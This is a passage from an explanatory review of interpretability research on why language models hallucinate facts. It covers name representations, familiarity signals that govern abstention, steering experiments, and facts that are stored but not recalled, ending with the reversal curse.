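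Whether mixed-up vectors caused the inconsistent answers is less clear. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the vector for a name into a prompt and asked the model which of two names it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the correlation between its accuracy and how well the vectors were separated was only 0.18, so separation accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

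A famous name can also displace an obscure one when the name is the answer. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives an example in which a prompt described Elon Ganor, but associations with Elon Musk dominated the model's final layer. The paper attributes this to descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur", which training text often links to Musk. Because the error arose while the model was identifying the person described, it isn't evidence that the model misread a subject name, though the two kinds of confusion look alike.

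### When the model adds too few facts

A model may combine the parts of a name correctly and still add little information to it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this fault from errors in selecting the answer. They used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a collection of factual statements in many wordings, and chose relations with only one correct answer, such as which country a city is the capital of. They tested Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion).

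Yu and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if the model's most probable capitalised token didn't begin the right answer, so their count includes low-confidence guesses as well as confident errors. Llama-2 was right about half the time, and the other two models about a quarter of the time.

For each wrong answer, the researchers translated the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject name into rankings of the model's vocabulary. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the lower-layer MLPs had supplied too little information. If it did, they called the error an extraction hallucination, meaning that the upper-layer attention heads had failed to select the available answer.

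| Model | Errors from too few facts | Errors from wrong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this measure, poor representation of the name explains most of GPT-J's errors but less than a third of those in the other two models. The measure may understate the role of poor representation because its cutoff is lenient. For Llama-2, the right answer only had to rank in the top 320 tokens in one of 32 layers. If its rank in each layer were random and independent, it would pass more than a quarter of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are related, which lowers that figure, but a country name might rank fairly high for any city, which would raise it. The measure could also overstate the role of poor representation, since Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a vector may contain the answer in a form this translation misses,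 especially in early layers.

Yu and colleagues also tested the two faults causally. Meng and colleagues had added noise to a name to make a correct answer wrong, and Yu's group instead looked for noise that would correct a wrong one. They recorded the model's vectors during an error, added random noise to the name's tokens and kept the samples that they counted as shifting the model's preference to the right answer. They then swapped single vectors between the original and noised runs and measured the change in the odds of the wrong answer against the right one. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the swap, but in either direction a large change would indicate that the vector matters to the error.

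The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the name for enrichment hallucinations, and from upper-layer attention just before the answer for extraction hallucinations. This supports the division between the two types, since the swaps didn't depend on the vocabulary rankings used to sort the errors. However, random noise can't supply a fact that the model lacks, so it may favor the right answer only by weakening the wrong one. The results are therefore clearer evidence of where the preference for the wrong answer arises than of an MLP failing to retrieve the right one.

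Yu and colleagues proposed three outward signs that would distinguish the faults. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Sign | Too few facts | Wrong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Association between the subject and the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between the subject and the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that failed to repair the error | 86% | 45% |
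| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

They measured association by comparing the vectors for the subject and the answer before the first layer. When the model selected the wrong fact, the subject was strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one. When the model had too few facts, both associations were weaker.

Adding noise to the input corrected more than half of the selection errors but only 14% of the others, which makes sense if the model was already close to giving the right answer when it made a selection error.

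The evidence on uncertainty is contradictory. According to the paper's text, models were less certain when they had too few facts. But the reported entropy is slightly higher for selection errors, which means that models were less certain when they made those errors.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to strengthen the right answer in the MLP outputs and favour it over the wrong one in the attention outputs. Llama-2 reached 47.6% accuracy on reworded versions of questions it had got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the method targeted both stages at once, the gain doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

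These percentages come from older models, GPT-J from 2021 and the other two from 2023. Later studies of names and tokens by Sakata and colleagues and by Busigin and Pinter included some newer models but didn't sort errors this way, so they neither confirm nor revise the percentages. The figures for GPT-J and Llama-2 differ greatly, which is a good reason not to assume that either applies to a current system.

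### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

If the facts are present at the name, we should be able to estimate how well a model will answer questions about someone before asking any. Gottesman and Geva (2024) built a probe called KEEN to do this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the vectors at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. They trained the probe to predict from this average the share of questions about that subject that the model would answer correctly.

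They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a question set by Mallen and colleagues, with about five questions on each subject. Across six versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 and Vicuna, predicted and actual accuracy on new subjects had a correlation of between 0.58 and 0.68. Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame, gave correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32. The vector therefore predicts the model's accuracy much better than page views do, but it leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

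The probe also worked for longer text. When the researchers trained it on biographies written by Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, its scores correlated with the share of accurate claims at between 0.66 and 0.77. A probe trained only on the short questions still had a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies. In a separate comparison, the probe's scores were lower for subjects where the models' responses more often included hedges or "I don't know."

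Gottesman and Geva also translated the vectors into vocabulary to see what the probe relied on. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while fragments, abbreviations and numbers lowered it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that a vector full of such fragments indicates a gap in the model's knowledge.

The probe can't identify which facts are missing. It might estimate that the model will get 55% of its claims about Napoleon right, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. A model could have a vector for Napoleon that encodes many facts and still lacks the one a user wants.

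### Whether the fact was ever learned

The main objection to this account is that a thin vector may mean the model never learned the facts. In that case the vector is a symptom, and missing training data is enough to explain the error. Gottesman and Geva's first fine-tuning result fits this objection well. When they trained Llama-2 on Wikipedia passages about a subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 16 percentage points on average and the KEEN score rose by 18. New facts made the vector richer, as both accounts predict.

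In the same experiment, training the model on one subject made it worse on others. For 85 of those other subjects, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while KEEN scores barely changed. Gottesman and Geva took the vectors at the name from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, bypassing most of the later layers. This restored accuracy to within about one percentage point of its original level. The model had learned the facts and still had them at the name, so these errors arose later in the network, not from missing knowledge or poor representation of the name.

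To defend the upstream account, researchers need cases where a model has learned a fact but can't recall it when given a particular name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking the same question with different names for the same subject. They tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, taking the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from one title to another. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, another name he uses.

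Every model sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Aliases and abbreviations caused the most trouble, especially initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*, while differences in accents and punctuation caused the least. In an earlier trial on PopQA questions, Pythia 12B gave inconsistent results for 23.7% of name pairs.

Some of these changes may be luck. Pythia gave baseball as José García Castro's sport but correctly gave soccer when the prompt used his nickname, Pepillo II. The model may have learned about the player under his nickname, or it may have produced "soccer" because the nickname sounds like a Spanish footballer's.

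Another form of the objection may still apply. If the training text never connected Jack Back with David Guetta, the model lacked the fact that they are the same person. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia 12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, and it did only modestly well.

Misspellings are better evidence, because a model doesn't need a separate biographical fact to connect two spellings. Pythia correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player, but called him an actor when the question spelled his name "Covaleski". Across the models, common errors in names usually caused more inconsistency than differences in accents or punctuation, but less than aliases. When a misspelling turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the model has probably learned the fact but failed to connect the misspelled name with it.

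Nishida and colleagues also counted names in the training text of ten models. The models tended to answer more accurately about subjects that appeared more often under any name, even after the researchers controlled for how often the name in the question appeared. Text about Pelé may therefore help a model answer questions that use his full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The relationship was weak, with no correlation reaching 0.2, but it suggests that models partly share facts between a subject's names instead of storing a separate set under each one.

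The study compared only the models' answers, not their internal vectors, so it can't establish that the error begins at the name. A more direct test would copy the vectors for "Coveleski" into the question about "Covaleski". If the answer changed to "baseball player", that would show the rest of the network could use the fact, and the misspelled name's representation would be the likely cause of the error.

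## The view that the model mistakes familiarity with a name for knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a false answer if it detects that the fact is missing. On this view, models have a crude way to do this. As the model processes a subject name, it adds a signal to the vector to mark the name as known or unknown, and a chat model uses this signal to decide whether to answer or abstain. Hallucinations occur when the signal is misleading. An invented name may register as familiar, or a famous name may lead the model to answer about a detail it never learned.

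Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the idea with Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Google's Gemma 2 2B declined to answer when they asked about him, but it made up an answer when they strengthened its signal for a known name.

### A signal for known and unknown names

To find the signal, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. The numbers in a residual vector are hard to interpret one at a time, because a property such as "concerns basketball" usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of them at once. The autoencoder learns a large set of these directions and rewrites each vector $x$ as a weighted sum:

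$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is the amount of that direction in the vector, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of directions used, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any one vector. Each direction, together with its amount, is a feature. A feature is active when its amount is above zero, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

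To find names that a model knew and names that it didn't, Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to complete sentences about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, such as a film's director and release date, and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong. They discarded the rest. They later repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of something it doesn't know, or know a film but not the attributes in the database.

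They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a feature for unknown names is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of names of each kind on which the feature is active. A feature that was active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

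To find general signs of familiarity, rather than features that worked only for films, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. They kept the top feature for known names and the top one for unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Wilson Brown".

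As a further check, they used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs on which each feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features usually responded in the right direction but were far from reliable. In the larger Gemma model, the known-name feature was active on more than a fifth of the songs that the model should never have encountered. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, since a new song can share its title with an old one. Even so, if the account is right, these mistakes should cause hallucinations.

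The features might instead track how predictable the text is. After "12 Angry", the word "Men" is easy to predict, whereas the last token of an unfamiliar title is usually a surprise. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features with the probability each model gave to the next token across a large sample of web text, and found correlations below 0.07. This is a fairly weak test because the features were active on fewer than 3% of tokens, and a feature that is almost always zero can't correlate strongly with something that varies at every token. The result makes it unlikely that the features only measure surprise, but surprise could still contribute.

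### How the signal affects the answer

Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-name feature to the vectors at the last token of the name and at later tokens in the prompt, the model declined nearly all of them. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced the number it declined. As a comparison, they steered with ten randomly chosen features. Adding the unknown-name feature could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

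They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature. Gemma then declined far fewer questions. In one respect this is better evidence than the steering result, because it removes something the model normally produces instead of adding a large amount of it. But the change applies to every layer and every token, so it doesn't show that the signal at the name is what matters.

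Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which hadn't yet learned to decline questions. They suggest that later training used a signal the model already had. The base model might use this signal to regulate recall, and the chat model might also use it to decide whether to decline a question.

The results on attention support the first of these uses. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads that help with extraction attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, while steering with the known-name feature increased their attention. An unfamiliar name would then weaken extraction as well as make the model more likely to abstain. If the model answers anyway, it does so with little information from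 the name.

The effect on attention was less consistent in the larger Gemma model. The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the random features did. In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-name feature had a significantly larger effect than only one of the ten, although the next-best unknown-name feature had a significantly larger effect than nine.

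Steering also affected abstention less in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. In Llama, steering with the known-name feature didn't reduce abstention at all. The evidence for this account is therefore clearest in a model with only 2 billion parameters.

### Abstaining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't have to detect names it has never seen, because it declines to answer by default and answers only when it recognises something. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers worked.

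The researchers built a substitute for the model's MLP sublayers out of 30 million features, which serve much the same purpose as those of a sparse autoencoder. They could then graph how the active features influenced each other and the next token for a single prompt. They tested the graphs by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". That is reasonable for a program that continues text, since the next word is almost certainly a sport. When asked the same question as a chat assistant, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

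In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed more strongly towards the apology. Much of the input to the "can't answer" features came from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed, and these seemed to switch on by default for any name.

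With Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated features that represent known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin didn't trigger this suppression, so the "can't answer" features stayed active, as they are by default.

The results of the interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But contrary to the researchers' expectations, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

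Lindsey and colleagues then looked at a hallucination that arose without any intervention. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their group, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

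Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined. It had apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to stop it from declining even though it couldn't name a paper he had written.

This explanation covers one hallucination in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. They also had to change the features by much more than the features vary in ordinary use, and they conclude that they identified only part of the mechanism.

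*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits the idea that models abstain by default. The study used a sparse autoencoder to examine how a small model declines questions, and found features for hedges, polite phrases and apologies, but none that marked an invented answer. If a model hallucinates because its default tendency to abstain has been suppressed, it doesn't need a feature that represents hallucination. But this is weak support, because the autoencoder may miss a feature that exists.

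### Where this account places the error

The familiarity signal arises at the subject name but affects a later decision. If the model wrongly registers Wilson Brown's name as known, the error is already in the vector at his name. Its consequence appears only when the model chooses between answering and abstaining, where the signal is one input to a wider circuit.

The Karpathy example is harder to classify. The model correctly treated his name as familiar. If it had never learned the title of any of his papers, the missing fact was an upstream fault, and answering anyway was a separate error. If it had learned one, the fault was downstream, because it had the information for a correct answer but gave a wrong one. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment explains why the model didn't abstain, but doesn't show whether it could have named a real paper.

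The two previous accounts explain why the right answer is missing. A misleading familiarity signal could also explain why the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining, if the model normally relies on that signal.

### Whether models rely on the signal

Steering is a poor test of this, because it can push a feature to values that never occur in ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, it answered "Berlin, Germany". With moderate steering on the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer. At a strength of 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it replied that the question was about a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled sentence about baseball.

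Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at more natural values. They first reproduced the main findings on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown names, strong steering increased abstention from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which looks for stock refusal phrases, gave 92% instead of 79%, so part of the apparent effect comes from how the answers are scored.

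They then set the unknown-name feature, only at the last token of the name, to a high but natural value, near the top 5% of those observed without steering. Abstention increased by 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. Next they used the value that the feature reaches under the original steering, nearly four times the highest natural value, and abstention increased by 12 points.

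Even at that extreme value, the effect was much smaller than the 46 points from the original method, which also changed tokens after the name. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different samples of questions from the same pool. Still, it suggests that most of the original effect depended on changes after the name, so the original effect is weaker evidence for a signal at the name itself.

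A single feature may be too narrow a measure of familiarity. Che and Li therefore also used the average difference between a model's vectors for known and unknown names as a direction. They paired questions about known names with questions about unknown ones and swapped the natural values between them. The table shows how much of the usual gap in abstention each swap reproduced or removed. The gap was about 28 percentage points for Gemma and 45 for Llama.

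| Signal at the name | Making a known name look unknown: share of gap reproduced | Making an unknown name look known: share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had an effect clearly different from zero. The average directions had much larger effects. In Llama, making a known name look unknown made the model abstain almost as often as it does for unknown names, while making an unknown name look known hardly changed its behaviour. In Gemma, making an unknown name look known had the larger effect.

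The second swap tests this explanation more directly because it gives an unknown name the signal of a known one. The result supports the explanation in Gemma but not in Llama. Che and Li point out that later parts of a network can compensate for a change at one token, so the small effect in Llama may understate the signal's role. Llama may also rely on several signals of familiarity, in which case one false signal wouldn't be enough to make it answer.

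Che and Li also tested whether the known-name feature explains why models answer more accurately when a question uses a familiar name. Gemma did better when asked for the genre of "Battlefield Play4Free" than of "BFP4F", an abbreviation for the same video game. Across 500 such pairs, the common name increased accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying only the known-name feature from one question to the other had no effect. Copying the whole vector at the name increased accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full difference.

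This is close to the test needed to follow up Nishida and colleagues' results on aliases and misspellings. It shows that the rest of the network can use the fact once it receives a good vector for the name, so errors with rare aliases can begin earlier, when the model forms that vector. But the familiarity feature accounted for none of the benefit, which suggests that recognising a name and representing the facts about it are at least partly separate.

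### Other attempts to control the signal

Other researchers have also found the signal easier to detect than to use for controlling a model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe distinguished the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

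They then steered the model along the average difference between the two groups, and it declined fewer questions and made up more answers. Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't change how often it declined. A direction they built from the words that tend to open cautious replies worked better, and cut the rate of invented answers to about 40%.

These results don't directly contradict Ferrando and colleagues, because Galeone and colleagues read the vector at the end of the prompt and amplified a feature from a later layer. Galeone and colleagues also used a small test set, and many of its invented names look fake. The results do show that a direction can identify unfamiliar names without being the one that makes a model abstain.

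Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Caio Vicentino on a Qwen model. Steering with single features didn't make the model's confidence better match its accuracy, and removing several features at once increased hallucination.

The strongest positive result comes from *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), which added a familiarity direction at one layer of a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Steering one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. A single direction can therefore both raise and lower refusals in a model six times the size of Gemma 2 2B. But like the original experiments, this one shows the effect of changing the signal artificially, and is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the signal's ordinary variation.

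These experiments give good evidence that models represent how familiar a name is, and that strongly changing this representation can change whether they answer. The evidence that a single feature normally controls this decision is poor. Familiarity more likely affects it through several directions and tokens, in proportions that differ between models.

### Recognising a person without knowing the fact

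Even a perfect familiarity signal couldn't prevent every hallucination. Like the score from Gottesman and Geva's probe, it applies to the name as a whole, so it can't show which facts about a person the model lacks.

Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known name allows this problem because it requires only two correct attributes. They looked for a separate signal of uncertainty about each question. Using an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they excluded questions the model declined to answer and searched for features that distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. They read the vectors just before the answer began.

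The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that the feature correctly ranks a randomly chosen right answer against a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model therefore contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong, but it answered anyway.

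Brzezinka's other 2026 paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows the difference between recognition and knowledge more clearly. It tested four Polish-language models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. For the athletes, the prompt asked "Who is this person?" and requested a one-sentence answer.

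Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across an MLP's neurons before the model began its answer. This measure distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for every model and type of name. It also distinguished famous names from obscure real ones, so the models weren't just reacting to odd spellings.

Recognition was therefore close to perfect even in the smallest model, but accuracy was not. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them.

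| Model size | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict grading | Famous athletes with five correct answers, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading was somewhat too harsh, because it could fail an answer that the length limit had cut off. But the lenient grading allowed for this, and the largest model still fell short on nine famous athletes. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

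In these errors, as in the Karpathy example, the model recognises the person and supplies a plausible detail of the right kind. Brzezinka found no measure that consistently separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes. With only 42 athletes per model, the experiment could easily have missed a moderately useful signal, but such a signal would clearly be much harder to find than familiarity.

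### Answering about names the model doesn't recognise

In its simplest form, the account predicts that a model will abstain when it correctly registers a name as unknown. The Polish models almost never abstained, even though their internal vectors distinguished invented athletes from famous ones almost perfectly. An automated review of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, found two refusals and one hedged reply. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstention.

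In these cases, the familiarity signal was correct as far as an outside measure could detect, but the models apparently hadn't learned to abstain in response to it. Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly in Galeone and colleagues' experiment, where it made up answers about invented things that a probe could identify without error. A false familiarity signal may explain some hallucinations, but a model can also hallucinate when the signal is correct.

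Recent commercial models still make the opposite mistake of treating an invented name as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. The same models recognised nearly all the public figures in the test and gave their age and gender with more than 97% accuracy.

A model's answer about whether it recognises a name may not match its internal signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name feature increased this lean only slightly. Some of the false claims by Gemini and GPT may therefore reflect a general tendency to say yes.

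Models also differ in how they respond to names they don't know. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared how well many models recognised different groups of people. Refusals were common for the least recognised groups and almost absent for the best known, as the account predicts. But some models never refused, and wrote confident biographies of people they didn't recognise. Every model was given the same names, so the difference probably comes largely from how developers trained each one to respond to names it doesn't recognise.

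## The view that the fact is stored but not retrieved

On this view, many hallucinations happen because the model fails to retrieve the right answer, even though it is stored in the weights. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but name the wrong band when asked which famous band first played there. A missing fact can't explain this error, because the model states the fact in reply to the first question.

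The Oasis example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but can't retrieve.

### Separating stored facts from missing ones

A fact is encoded if a model can reproduce it in at least one context, whether or not the model can answer questions about it. To count such facts, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

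| What the questions measure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name, or read the passage and answer a question about the bassist |
| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians |
| Knowledge, reverse | 2 | Name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with them |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions again, with four options to choose from |

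The direct questions follow the order of the two names in the Wikipedia text, and the reverse questions swap them. Each comes in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational.

Thirteen models from OpenAI and Google answered every question eight times. A model's grade on question $q$ is $g(q) = c/(c+i)$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones. For a fact $f$ with encoding tasks $\mathcal{E}_f$ and knowledge questions $\mathcal{Q}_f$, the definitions are

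$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in \mathcal{Q}_f$$

The researchers ran the test with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. They measured encoding only without thinking, since a model that thinks might work out a fact it hadn't stored. Abstentions and partly correct answers didn't count towards the grades, but they made up less than 5% of responses, so most of the failures were false answers.

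| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

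GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall without it. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which these percentages don't cover.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, their storage of facts improves more than their recall. Their figures for Gemma 3 only partly support this. Recall failures become more common as the models grow, but mainly because larger models store more facts. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled without thinking rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest.

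The results also cast doubt on the usual view that models make errors about obscure subjects because they never learned the facts. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. In other leading models, the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

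### How much the gap shows

The encoding test is easier to pass than the knowledge test because a model has to succeed at only one of two tasks to pass the first, but at all four tasks to pass the second. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others. It would be counted as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. That gap is about as wide as GPT-5's, even though this model would be no better at completing passages than at answering questions.

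This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a model that answers one question about a fact correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. The researchers also ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two wordings. But a model can have the same overall accuracy with both wordings and still get different facts wrong with each.

A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. By that standard, it had encoded but could not recall about 16% of all the facts, and had failed to encode about 5%. Recall failures still outnumber encoding failures by about three to one, compared with about seven to one when the reverse questions are included.

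A model could also guess the answer from the Wikipedia passage, which averages about 100 words, so some of the "encoded" facts may never have been stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess. For example, a passage that places an airline in Johannesburg can't test whether a model knows the airline's country. They also raised the passing grade from 50% to 99%, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. That makes lucky answers an unlikely explanation, but a model could still infer the correct answer from a passage every time.

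The smallest Gemma passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the passages. A stronger model might infer more. Running the same test on passages about events after a model's training ended would show how many answers it can infer, since it couldn't have stored those facts.

The conclusion is also limited because WikiProfile's facts come from Wikipedia. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and many websites copy it, so even a fact from a page with few readers may appear in the training data many times. The statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues concerns facts that appear once or never, such as most people's birthdays. A model could encode nearly all of WikiProfile but hardly any of those birthdays, so the two results are compatible.

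### Names that models recall in one direction

The Oasis error is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with "A". The term comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the main experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one set of sentences and after it in another. When the researchers gave a model a description that it had seen only after the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

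This may be because, to predict the film's title, a model has to associate it with the name it has just read. Enrichment can then add the film to the vector at "Barrington". But the sentence never requires the model to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the title, so the model may not learn to add anything about her to the vector at the title.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. It compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the text on both sides. On a reversed task, where the models had to give a description from a name, GLM was about 80% accurate and Llama 0%. Training Llama to use text in both directions raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

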